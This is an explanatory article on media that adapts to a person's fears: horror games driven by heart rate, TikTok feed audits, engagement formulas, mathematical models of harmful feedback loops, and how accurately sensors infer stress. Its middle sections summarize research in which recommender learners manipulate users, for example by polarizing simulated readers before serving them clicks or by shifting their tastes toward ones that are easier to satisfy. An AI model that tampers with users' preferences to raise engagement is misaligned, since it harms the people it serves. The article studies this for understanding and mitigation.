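# Adaptive content that optimizes against an individual's fears and psychological profile

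## How content is adapted to one person's fears

Adaptive content is media that a computer system selects or alters for one person based on that person's past reactions. Most of it is harmless, such as a racing game that slows the rival cars for a weak driver or a film service that lists comedies first for someone who finishes them. The harder cases are systems that score better the more fear, sadness or worry the person shows.

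In *Bring to Light* (2018), a virtual-reality horror game set in a wrecked subway, players can wear a heart-rate monitor. Keith Makse, the studio's owner, says in the World Economic Forum's *This VR horror game is only as scary as your heart can handle* (2018) that a low heart rate triggers jump scares, crawling things and doors that shake as the player walks past.

A video feed can do something similar without a sensor. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran automated accounts on TikTok, each with a scripted interest that nobody typed into the app, and 9to5Mac described one whose interest was sadness. Less than three minutes in, the account was shown a sad 35-second clip, its fifteenth video, and watched it twice. The app showed it another sad video 23 videos later. The app then showed it more videos about relationships, but the account swiped past most of them and lingered on videos about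 anxiety and depression. After 224 videos, or about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos the app showed it were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that bots do not behave like real users, which is a fair and important point.

### The affective loop

Engineers describe systems like the horror game as an affective loop, a cycle with four phases. *Affective Game Computing* (Yannakakis and Melhart, 2023) calls them elicitation, sensing, detection and adaptation. The system presents something to stir an emotion, records the person's reaction, infers their emotional state from it and chooses what to present next.

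To elicit emotion, a system needs material that moves people and that it can vary. A game's genre and platform stay fixed during play, so the system has to vary the characters and the content, such as sounds, lighting, level layout and the number of enemies. A feed varies its material by choosing among videos that other people have uploaded.

To detect fear, the system needs a signal it can match to a cause. A jump in heart rate means little unless the software logged what was on the screen at that moment. Body sensors are noisy and intrusive, and few people own them, so outside the laboratory the only signal available is often what a person does in the game or app.

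To detect a player's state, the system needs a model that infers it from signals, and that model has to learn from labelled examples. Players or observers usually create these by going through recordings, which is slow work whether they give a number, choose a category, or mark one stretch of play as tenser than another. Yannakakis and Melhart prefer comparisons because they consider models fitted to raw numerical ratings unreliable.

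Adaptation needs a rule for choosing what comes next, when it comes, and how strong it is, and that rule needs a goal. Yannakakis and Melhart's definition says the game should keep the player's experience within predetermined bounds, but many systems that adapt to people have no such bounds.

StartleMart is a game for patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient walks around a virtual supermarket while a sensor takes readings from their skin. The game estimates the patient's stress from these readings and triggers war sounds, awkward social scenes or flashbacks to suit that stress level.

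### Signals and profiles

Researchers commonly describe an emotional state on two scales. Arousal is how activated the person is, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is (Giżycka, Nalepa and Jemioło, 2018, *Aided with emotions*). Terror and delight are both high in arousal but at opposite ends of valence, while despair can be low in both.

Heart rate and electrodermal activity (changes in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating) both reflect the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without conscious effort. They are mainly useful for measuring arousal. A skin sensor alone will not distinguish a player who is enjoying the fright from one who badly wants it to stop. Graham McAllister, founder of a game-research studio, told Vincent (2018) in *This video game knows when you're scared* that he would not call such measures "a strong indicator of emotions".

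Valence, or how pleasant a feeling is, is easier to read from the face. A camera can record facial expressions, and where a headset covers the face, electrodes on the facial muscles can be used instead. Reidy, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Electromyography-based Adaptive Virtual Reality Gaming for Cognitive Training*, used such electrodes to adjust the difficulty of memory games. They wanted to measure arousal as well as valence because boredom with a task that is too easy and frustration with one that is too hard are both unpleasant, but bored players are calm and frustrated players are agitated.

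Systems can also use behaviour (pauses, replays, skips, return visits) and text that the person types into a search box or a chat. These signals cost almost nothing to collect, and people mostly give them off without thinking. Reidy and colleagues distinguish ordinary biofeedback, in which players deliberately control their bodies to influence the game, from affective feedback, in which the system acts on the signal even though players aren't deliberately controlling it. Someone who pauses over an upsetting clip may not know that the system is responding to the pause.

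From all this, a system keeps a psychological profile, which is a stored or inferred description of the person's traits, fears, moods and vulnerabilities that it uses to choose content. The profile can be explicit. In VRROOM's *'Bring To Light' Will Make Your Heart Race In VR*, Makse said that the heart-rate monitor in his horror game helps the studio learn which triggers scare each player. The profile can also be a row of numbers that no person has ever read, as it usually is in feeds.

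### From affective computing to feeds and chatbots

The computer scientist Rosalind Picard named the field of affective computing in 1995. Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, recalls defining it from the start as computing that "relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion".

The term "affective loop" had a gentler origin in *eMoto*, a 2005 study by Sundström, Ståhl and Höök. They built a phone messaging service in which people shook or squeezed a stylus to choose colours and shapes for the background of a text message. The gesture was meant to deepen the feeling, and the animated background to deepen it further, in a repeating cycle. Twelve of 18 test users got physically and emotionally involved. The designers wanted people to express their own emotions, and they rejected the idea of a system that interprets emotions for them. Games researchers later used the same term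 for systems that do interpret people's emotions.

*Left 4 Dead*, a 2008 zombie shooter, changed the number and position of its enemies according to the players' performance and an estimate of their emotional intensity. *Experience-Driven Procedural Content Generation* (2011) proposed a general framework in which a computational model of the user's experience guides the automatic creation of content. Such a system could create new scares to suit the user instead of choosing from ready-made ones.

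Recommender systems, the software that selects what appears in a feed, developed separately and without a particular focus on emotion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* traces them from Amazon's "customers who bought this also bought that" in the late 1990s to Facebook's hand-written ranking formula of 2010, and then to machine-learned predictions of how each user will respond to each post. TikTok went furthest, making the algorithm nearly the whole product.

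Chatbots combine the two lines. The text of the conversation is both the stimulus and the signal, and the system writes its own next message. Developers also train many chatbots on human feedback. People mark replies as good or bad, or pick the better of two, and training shifts the model toward the replies they favoured. Yannakakis and Melhart point out that even a plain like or dislike encodes a kind of affective feedback.

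### Three objectives

Two systems with the same sensors can treat a frightened person in opposite ways, depending on what their designers reward them for. Let c be the next piece of content, R(c) the person's response to it, T a target level for that response, and E[ ] an average over possible outcomes.

- Maximize a response: choose c to make E[R(c)] as large as possible.
- Hold a setpoint: choose c to make E[(R(c) − T)²] as small as possible.
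- Maximize engagement as a proxy: choose c to make w₁P₁(c) + w₂P₂(c) + … as large as possible, where each P is the predicted chance or amount of some action, such as a like or a minute of viewing, and each w is the weight the company gives it.

Suppose a game measures heart rate, with a target of 110 beats a minute, and another scare would raise the player's from 130 to 140. A system that maximizes heart rate would deliver the scare. A setpoint controller, which minimizes the squared difference from the target, would not, because the scare would increase that error from 400 to 900. Both systems would scare a bored player whose heart rate was well below the target.

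Many published game systems aim for a setpoint rather than a maximum. *Left 4 Dead* follows a tension curve fixed in advance, which is a moving setpoint. *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (2024) describes a program that receives a target arousal trace and generates a racetrack meant to produce it in a particular type of player. Even *Bring to Light* is less of a maximizer than its publicity suggests, since Makse told Entrevestor that the studio also wanted to detect when players "might be too scared". A setpoint is not safe in itself, because a studio could choose T badly.

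The Knight First Amendment Institute defines engagement as any score based only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. Platforms use it because clicks and viewing time give feedback on every item, while they have no good way to measure how a decision about one post affects long-term goals such as revenue or user satisfaction. But engagement is only a proxy for those goals, and increasing it doesn't always advance them. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading thumbnails spread until the company switched to expected watch time. In 2018 Facebook began to score posts for "meaningful social interactions", hoping to favour friends and family, but by 2019 it was finding that divisive and outrageous posts had gained reach instead.

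TikTok's version became public through a leaked document that the New York Times obtained. Gizmodo Australia reproduced the simplified formula:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

*What Makes TikTok Tick* notes that the Times did not define the formula's terms, but the natural reading is that it multiplies predicted behaviour by the value the company puts on that behaviour. The same account gives the larger aims as time spent in the app and repeat use. Nothing in the formula refers to fear, sadness or arousal.

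### Exploiting a fear without representing it

A recommendation algorithm could adapt to a person's fears without having any label for them, as a technique called matrix factorization shows. Take a large table with a row for each user, a column for each video, and a mark wherever a user engaged with a video. The algorithm looks for a small set of hidden attributes of videos, and matching tastes in users, that would reproduce the marks. If some people like funny videos and others like informative ones, it will find two attributes that roughly correspond to "funny" and "informative", even though it has no labels for them and no data on what the videos contain. In the same way, it could find an attribute that amounts to "holds the attention of people who worry about their health". Large social platforms now use other methods, which represent users and posts as points in a space of several hundred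 dimensions, but those dimensions have no labels either.

Something similar has happened with race. Black Netflix users complained that the service chose thumbnails featuring minor Black characters for them. Netflix replied that it never asks about race. Both could be right, because viewing history is enough to infer a user's race or something close to it.

For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. Half began by searching for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half for phrases such as "depression help". Some then watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer than the rest, and such videos came to fill about 45% of their feeds, whichever search they had started with. For accounts that skipped these videos, the share was 11 to 13%. Accounts that had searched for help were shown more supportive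 material, but watch time determined how much of the feed was about mental health.

Feed algorithms are rather bad at predicting what an individual user will engage with. The Knight First Amendment Institute puts the chance that a user engages with a given recommendation below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The algorithms do better in aggregate, at finding niche material and the subset of people who will respond to it, which is the relevant ability for anyone worried about vulnerable users.

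### When a loop is harmful

A harmful loop is one in which the system's adaptation and the person's reactions reinforce each other and leave the person worse off. To make that testable, compare a kind of content a that the system chose with an alternative b that it could have chosen. Write x(a) and x(b) for the state the person ends up in after each, r(a, x) for the reward the system gets by showing a to someone in state x, and W for how well the person is doing by some standard that does not depend on r. A harmful loop meets three conditions:

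1. Change: the system's choice alters the person, so x(a) differs from x(b).
2. Reinforcement: the alteration raises the reward for the same choice, so r(a, x(a)) is greater than r(a, x(b)).
3. Harm: the person is worse off for it, so W(x(a)) is less than W(x(b)).

Many things meet only two of the three conditions. A scare that gives a player nightmares and makes her delete the game has changed and harmed her, but there is no loop. A music service that teaches someone to love jazz has a loop and changes the listener, but does no harm.

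The best evidence on whether content changes a person comes from randomly assigning people to different content or ranking rules, then measuring them with an instrument the system does not control. Bots cannot provide this evidence, so TikTok's objection applies here. The Wall Street Journal's account followed a fixed script and was exactly as "sad" after 224 videos as before the first, so all the narrowing took place in the app's estimate of it. The tests in Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) isolate the app's half of the loop. Researchers replayed a viewing history in which 4.9% of the videos were sad ones watched through, then collected recommendations without sending TikTok any further signal. Almost 13% of the recommended videos were sad. The sample was 12 accounts, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that results of this kind reproduce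 poorly and quickly become outdated. Even taken at face value, the tests show that the app amplifies sad content but not how this affects a person.

Reinforcement is the hardest condition to show. If someone watches more and more frightening videos, the feed may have made her more anxious, or it may have been responding to anxiety she already had. A viewing log would look the same in either case. Telling them apart requires evidence that randomly varied earlier exposure made people respond more strongly to the same kind of material, an effect psychologists call sensitization. Habituation, in which the response weakens, is evidence against reinforcement, though an optimizing system may respond to it by showing more intense material. Platforms hold data that could settle much of this, but outside researchers mostly lack access to it.

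Harm should be measured with something outside the system's feedback loop, such as a symptom questionnaire, sleep, a clinician's assessment, or what people say they want when asked. Watch time is unsuitable because it is the reward the system optimizes. Fear is also unsuitable, because StartleMart frightens its patients in order to treat them. Stated preference is a reasonable candidate, and it does differ from engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets an engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Ranking by stated preference reduced angry and hostile material but may also have strengthened echo chambers, so it is an imperfect measure of what is good for people.

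The measure also has to cover a long enough stretch of viewing. In late 2021, TikTok announced tests to break up runs of videos on sadness, extreme dieting and similar themes. The company said such content may be "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters", as quoted in Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026). A study that has people rate one clip at a time would miss that kind of harm.

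## What theory predicts about harmful loops

Theorists study harmful loops by representing a person's state as a number and calculating how a system's choices will change it. The first two models below use made-up round numbers only to show the arithmetic.

### Steady fear, stronger content

Let x be the intensity of the content, h the person's habituation, and r the fear she feels, with r = x − h. Suppose each session raises h by 0.2r. If h starts at 0 and a horror game shows content of intensity 5 every session, her fear goes from 5 to 4 to 3.2 and keeps falling by a fifth each session.

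A setpoint controller with a target of 5 compensates for this by strengthening the content. The first session raises h to 1, so the second session needs x = 6 and the third needs 7. After five sessions, the game needs content of intensity 10 to produce the same fear of 5. A chart of her fear would be flat, so anyone checking the game would need a log of the content to see that its intensity had doubled. The doubling may be harmless, as it is for a horror fan who works up to stronger films, but the model has no term for harm and so can't be used to tell.

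Some people sensitize instead. Suppose each session lowers h by 0.1r, and let h go below zero, meaning that the person frightens more easily than she did at the start. A maximizer always shows its strongest content, say x = 10. Her fear then rises by a tenth each session, from 10 to 11 to 12.1, although the content never changes. That meets the first two conditions for a harmful loop, change and reinforcement. A setpoint controller with a target of 5 would weaken the content to 4.5 in the second session and 4 in the third. Her fear would stay at 5, but h would still fall by 0.5 each session, so she would keep becoming more sensitive.

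Which design is riskier therefore depends on the person. The setpoint controller is riskier for someone who habituates because it keeps escalating, whereas a maximizer already at full strength has nothing stronger to show, so the person's fear fades. The maximizer is riskier for someone who sensitizes.

### How a topic takes over a feed

A feed needs a different model, because it mostly varies how often a topic appears. Take videos about illness, and suppose that

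share next round = b + g × share now

Here b is the share that arrives regardless of what the person did last time, through friends' posts, trending clips or random trials, and g is how much of the current share carries over into the next round.

When g is below 1, the topic's share of the feed settles at b/(1 − g), which is very sensitive to g when g is close to 1. With b = 0.05 and g = 0.8, the share goes from 5% to 9% to 12.2% and eventually settles at 25%. It settles at 50% with g = 0.9 and at 100% with g = 0.95. When g is 1 or more, the topic grows until it fills the feed, gaining five percentage points a round if g is exactly 1.

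The value of g depends on how much longer the person lingers on the topic than on other videos, how strongly the ranking algorithm turns that attention into more of the same, and how much of what she watches comes from recommendations. Simulations often make the last of these an explicit setting. *EchoTrace* (2026) feeds only a chosen fraction of the recommended items back into the next round's data and takes the rest from records of what users actually did. If g is proportional to that fraction, halving the fraction cuts g from 0.9 to 0.45, and the resting share drops from 50% to about 9%. Competing content also lowers g, because other videos take some of the places.

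This model assumes that the viewer, like a scripted bot, never changes. If the videos make her more anxious, and anxiety makes her linger, then g rises with each round, and a loop that would have settled may not. In the week-long TikTok test by Jamie and colleagues, mental health videos did not take over the whole feed, which suggests that g was below 1, though a week is a short time to judge by.

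### Interest that runs to extremes

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and three colleagues at DeepMind worked out when a user's interest would grow without limit. They give each item, or category of items, a number for the user's interest in it. In their simplest case, the next value is (1 + k) times the present value, plus a constant. This is the feed equation with 1 + k in place of g and no ceiling at 100%. If k is above zero, interest grows exponentially.

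Their two main theorems allow for chance. In these theorems, interest is weakly degenerate if it is certain to stray beyond any limit, however large, at some time. Interest meets this definition if it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below it. This condition is very mild and doesn't require reinforcement, since an interest that wanders up and down at random, with no push in either direction, also satisfies it.

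Strong degeneracy means that interest goes to plus or minus infinity and never returns. The theorem for it needs more assumptions. Steps must have a maximum size, and on average interest must keep rising by at least a fixed amount when it is already very high and keep falling when it is very low. The runaway therefore follows from the assumption that reinforcement never wears off.

The paper then compares rankers in a simulation with 100 items, shown five at a time over 5,000 steps. A click moved the user's interest in an item in one direction, and a non-click moved it in the other. Every ranker except the random one soon narrowed its recommendations to about five items. A ranker that knew the user's interests perfectly drove them to extremes faster than rankers that had to learn them, and one that picked the items in which interest was changing fastest was faster still. Even random recommendations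 caused slow drift, so in this model the tendency to drift comes from the user, and the ranker affects how fast it happens.

When the pool of items grew in proportion to time, the random ranker and two standard learning algorithms stopped driving interest to extremes, because no item came up often enough. The two perfectly informed rankers still did so. TikTok and YouTube gain new videos every minute, but the danger for a worried person lies in the category, and more videos about heart attacks don't increase the number of categories.

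Other assumptions about psychology give a different answer. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) builds its equations from three known effects: people come to like what they see often, they learn from rewards, and they drift back toward a personal baseline. It proves that preferences stay bounded under any mixture of the three, whatever the system recommends. Bounded preferences can still be harmful, since a person can be miserable at a finite level of anxiety. But the proof shows that the runaway preferences in Jiang and colleagues' theorem come from their assumptions about users, which only experiments on people can check.

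Two recent papers in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, model the problem from the company's side. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), a platform chooses weights for engagement, polarization, stable preferences and diversity, and recommends whatever is best under those weights. If engagement weighs too much, opinions can grow without limit, or there may be no best policy. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) describes five ways this can fail. In one, a best policy exists but the unstable opinions keep growing under it, so an engineer could solve the stated problem correctly and get a result that nobody at the company intended.

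### Drift without a plan

None of this requires a system that looks ahead. A ranker that goes by predicted engagement is often myopic, as *Impatient Bandits* (2025) notes: it counts only the response to the item it is about to show. A long-horizon learner instead tries to maximize

E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

where R₁ is the reward now, R₂ the reward at the next step, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0 the learner is myopic. Engineers usually train long-horizon systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to more reward in total.

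In an invented example, a calm video earns five minutes of viewing and leaves the viewer as she was. A frightening one earns four minutes but leaves her uneasy enough to watch an extra minute of each of the next ten videos. The myopic ranker, which counts only the current video's viewing time, shows the calm one. A learner that counts all later viewing in full has an incentive to change the viewer, so it shows the frightening one, which loses one minute now but gains ten later.

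Now suppose she would watch the frightening video for six minutes. Both systems would show it, and she would end up equally uneasy. The myopic ranker has no incentive to make her uneasy, but its next choices will respond to the viewing habits of an uneasy person. Making a system myopic removes its incentive to change people, but it can still change them and drift into a harmful loop.

### An incentive to change the user

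Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions, as its designers intended, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict.

The paper distinguishes between incentives that are present, hidden, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden if the learning method would not detect it, however long the training, and revealed if the method would. It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way. Myopic training tends to hide the incentive to change users, because it never links the learner's choices to their later effects.

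Krueger and colleagues tested how well this hiding works with a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains the program half a point now but loses it a full point at the next step, so a truly myopic program should defect. Ordinary myopic training did produce defection. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs began to cooperate, giving up points now for more later, although each was still training only on its immediate reward. Those that happened to cooperate scored better, so the procedure copied them more often.

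Even without that outer layer, a supposedly myopic version of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate just as it received the benefits of earlier cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was.

In the paper's simulated news feed, population-based training made predictions more accurate and also shifted users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built in the shift itself by making every article shown raise interest in its topic. They found that the training method can make such a shift larger without any change to the performance measure. This matters for real feeds because a company that tries several rankers on live users and keeps the one with the best monthly figures is using much the same selection process, only more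 slowly.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if influencing the user's hidden opinions would raise later reward. A system exploits it if, in at least one situation, the system chooses differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. By that test, the long-horizon learner in the invented example tampers when the frightening video earns four minutes, since it would otherwise have shown the calm one, but not when the frightening video earns six.

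Their simulation gave a Q-learning program 30 recommendations per user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more attached to their own, an effect that the researchers based loosely on studies of polarization. The program learned a policy in stages:

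- For roughly the first quarter, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles and so found out what they were like.
- In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and this made them more left-wing.
- In the second half it showed them left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks.

It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not polarize centrists, since doing so would have brought no gain. The same pattern held for users whose starting opinions had not appeared in training.

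A crude alternative scored about as well by recommending at random for a third of the time and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary for a good score, yet the learner converged on it each time the researchers retrained it. That convergence is worrying, but the similar scores mean that a company in this position could give up tampering and lose little. As the paper states, the study was limited to three sources and 30 steps, and the researchers built in the polarizing effect for the program to find.

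*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one on the same simulated users. Each user's taste was represented as an angle, which began near 130°. At two other angles, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could score higher with them. The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated users. In the last two rows, the same choices are scored by other standards.

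| Standard | Myopic | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by the user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By the tastes the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the tastes the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system achieved higher engagement by shifting users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original preferences, the content it gave them had slightly negative value. The myopic system shifted users in the same direction, but less far. Carroll and colleagues could undo most of the damage by penalizing induced preference shifts during training. They also say that they chose a setting in which the incentive to shift preferences would have an effect, and that real settings may not all be like this.

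Companies do optimize for the longer term. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has deployed rewards for deeper sessions and for interests beyond a user's established ones, and that these improved engagement and retention in live tests. These results are not evidence that Pinterest shifts anyone's preferences for the worse. A longer horizon can even protect people, because a system rewarded for return visits loses reward when it drives someone away. The danger is mainly to people who keep using a system that harms them. This problem is not limited to feeds. Krueger and colleagues note that any system trained on human feedback, which includes many chatbots, might get better feedback by changing what people approve of.

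### Long sessions that the user does not want

Engagement can also diverge from welfare when nobody's preferences change. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party, which a guest may empty while still hoping that the host won't refill it.

They divide the user into an impulsive part, which reacts only to the current item, and a thoughtful part, whose preferences count as the person's real ones. Let v be the average value of an item to the thoughtful part, and W what she could have got from spending that time elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item grips the impulsive part, which then goes on to the next item regardless. The paper calls p the content's "moreishness". If she visits at all, then on average

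items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when she is glad to be there, and the second covers the time when she is done but can't stop. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the formulas give these figures:

| Moreishness p | Items watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
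| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| higher | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

As a platform raises p, her sessions lengthen steadily until she suddenly quits. Engagement is highest at exactly the point where the visit is worth nothing to her, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds in general when only moreishness varies. The platform in their model means well, but it sees how long she stays and not what the visit is worth to her. Because better content would also lengthen sessions, it can't tell whether it has made the content better or just more moreish. If gripping items are also more valuable, engagement and welfare rise together for a while before they diverge.

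The model has no loop, since the items are independent of one another and p stays fixed during a session. It also limits the harm a feed can do. The user's thoughtful part forecasts correctly and stays away if a visit would leave her worse off on average, so a feed can waste her evening but can't, on average, do worse than that. Someone who misjudges how a night of frightening videos will affect her lacks that protection.

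When a person's preferences change, it is unclear whether the earlier or later ones should count. A woman who has come to want alarming health videos may be satisfied with a feed that serves her badly by the standards she held a year ago. But by those same standards, a feed that got her interested in chemistry would also have served her badly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight natural ways of defining what a system should aim for in such cases, and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to use. Measuring sleep or symptoms instead of preferences avoids the problem only where people agree on what counts as harm.

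### What simulations of whole platforms add

The models so far follow one user or a handful. Outside researchers can rarely run long experiments on live platforms, so larger simulations start from real records and let a recommender retrain on the choices it has influenced.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase histories and reported that the loop made individual shoppers' purchases more varied while concentrating total demand on fewer products. Four months later, the team revised the finding about individual shoppers in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026). They ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, and varied the adoption rate, which is the chance that a user takes a recommended item instead of choosing alone. At the end of the run,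 users who relied more on recommendations often had more varied histories. But when the team followed users through time at a fixed adoption rate, individual variety fell steadily in every case.

Barlacchi and colleagues report that variety fell at all adoption rates from 0 to 1, with similar trends, even though simulated users at 0 ignored the recommender completely. The rule for independent choice, which draws 40% of a user's options from her own past favourites, must therefore account for a good part of the decline. The result doesn't prove that recommenders narrow people's choices.

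Concentration across the whole population behaved more like the feed model with g below 1. It rose quickly at first and then more slowly, which suggests it was approaching a limit. With one algorithm on the Amazon data, a standard measure of concentration that runs from 0 to 1 ended at 0.71 without recommendations and 0.95 when users always followed them. The changes were much smaller on Last.fm. A loop may therefore have a large effect in one market and little effect in another, and neither of these markets involves content based on fear.

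### Where the argument is weakest

The users in these studies are simulated, so no real person is frightened. The newest simulations use language models instead of equations to play the users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each agent has a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on what it has seen. Agents like these can produce plausible clicks, but it is unknown whether they sensitize to frightening videos at the rate a person would. That rate matters because, in the toy model of fear, its sign determines whether a maximizer's effect fades or keeps growing.

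Researchers usually build harm into these models as an assumption. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, simulate a feed for users with signs of suicidal thinking and show that their add-on blocks harmful items when a user is in crisis. They assume that ordinary rankers trap such users and make them worse. That may well be true, and it is a reasonable premise for designing a safeguard, but the simulation isn't evidence for it. In Krueger and colleagues' news feed and in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the researchers also specified the effect on the user, and the program learned to use it. These studies show what a learning system would do if people were susceptible in a given way, but not how susceptible people are.

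Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) prove in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* that users in their model can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in opinion by deliberately consuming less, while still benefiting from the platform. To do this, users must notice the influence, which is harder for someone who feels she is only keeping informed about a danger.

Competing content is the most serious objection. In *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), opinions barely moved when the system had many different stances to recommend, and neutral or viral content could reduce radicalization. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) models extreme topics as valuable to few people. Users who blindly followed recommendations would end up in niche material, but users who chose by their own preferences mostly skipped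 it, and the recommender then showed it less. These results are a good reason to expect g to stay well below 1 for the average user.

The protection is weakest for the few users who do want the material. A person with a strong fear of illness doesn't skip illness videos, because they matter to her, and other content is less likely to draw her away. Because such users are few, they would barely affect an average across all users.

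How well a system must know a user to cause harm depends on how the harm arises. In the simulated news feed, population-based training shifted users more than ordinary training did, but only among programs that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. At low accuracy, it shifted them less. Manipulation of this kind, which looks deliberate, requires a good model of the user, while myopic drift can happen with a much weaker one because watch time alone can drive it.

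## How well systems infer fear and psychological traits

An affective loop responds to the system's estimate of how a person feels, so its effects depend partly on how accurate that estimate is. Validation studies usually compare these estimates with the person's own report or with whether the person was doing a task designed to upset them. Much of the work on body sensors concerns stress rather than fear, because researchers can easily produce stress by giving people a hard memory task and having a stranger act disapprovingly.

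### What body sensors track

The sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system readies the body for action and speeds the heart up, while the parasympathetic branch slows it down at rest. Heart rate variability is the variation in the interval between beats. A common measure is the square root of the average squared change from one interval to the next. For example, intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds change by 50, 60 and 50, which gives a variability of about 54 milliseconds. This figure mainly reflects parasympathetic activity and tends to fall under stress.

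Electrodermal activity comes from the sweat glands, which only the sympathetic branch controls. The signal consists of a slowly drifting level and brief responses added to it. According to *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (Liu and Ning, 2026), a brief response takes one to three seconds to rise and another two to ten to fall halfway back. Two scares a few seconds apart therefore produce overlapping responses, and it may be hard to determine from the signal which scare worked.

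Physical effort affects all these signals. Bosch (2026), in *Separating Acute Psychological Stress from Physical Exertion in Biometric Signals*, had 19 people sit, walk and cycle, with and without a memory task. During the task, an experimenter frowned and made disapproving noises at their mistakes. The task raised skin conductance in all three activities, but exertion raised it more. The average level was 3.4 when people sat calmly, 4.4 when they sat under stress and 5.4 when they cycled without the task. A game that used only skin conductance could therefore mistake exertion for fear.

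Heart rate in the same experiment followed exertion and showed no reliable response to the task. But the experiment was too small to detect weak effects, and *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that heart rate was more strongly linked to self-reported stress than the other bodily measures it compared. Heart rate may therefore be useful when someone is sitting still, but it is a worse guide in virtual reality, where players duck, turn and swing their arms.

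### Baselines and new settings

Resting levels differ so much between people that raw readings are hard to compare. Researchers usually convert each reading x into

z = (x − m)/s

where m is the person's average and s the standard deviation, a measure of how much her readings normally vary. If s is 5, a heart rate of 90 gives z = 6 for someone who rests at 60, and z = 1 for someone who rests at 85.

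Estimates of fear depend on the baseline used. Bosch compared people's heart signals with their own readings from the calm sitting condition. Liu and Ning used the average of each whole recording, which a live game can't calculate while the session is still running. A game can measure the player for a few minutes before play starts, but if she arrives nervous, her baseline will be high and the game will underestimate her fear.

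Liu and Ning also tested how well stress detectors work on people whose data was not used in training. They used skin-conductance recordings of 95 people from five datasets, which covered driving, office work and laboratory tasks. They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. If stress and calm are equally common and the detector is equally good at both, a score of 0.4 means it is right 70% of the time.

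The best models scored about 0.44 on new people from a dataset they had trained on. One neural network averaged 0.41 on this test, but only 0.22 when it was trained on four of the datasets and tested on the fifth, which is roughly a drop from 71% correct to 61%. Extra training on labelled recordings of other people in the new setting brought its score back to 0.41. A company that can collect labels from its own users should therefore do better than one that buys a detector built elsewhere.

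In one pairing of datasets, a model caught 95% of the stressed moments but also labelled 97% of the calm ones as stressed. It was fairly good at ranking moments by stress level, and a different cut-off might have corrected much of the error. Without that correction, a horror game that aims for a set level of fear would treat nearly every player as terrified and keep toning itself down.

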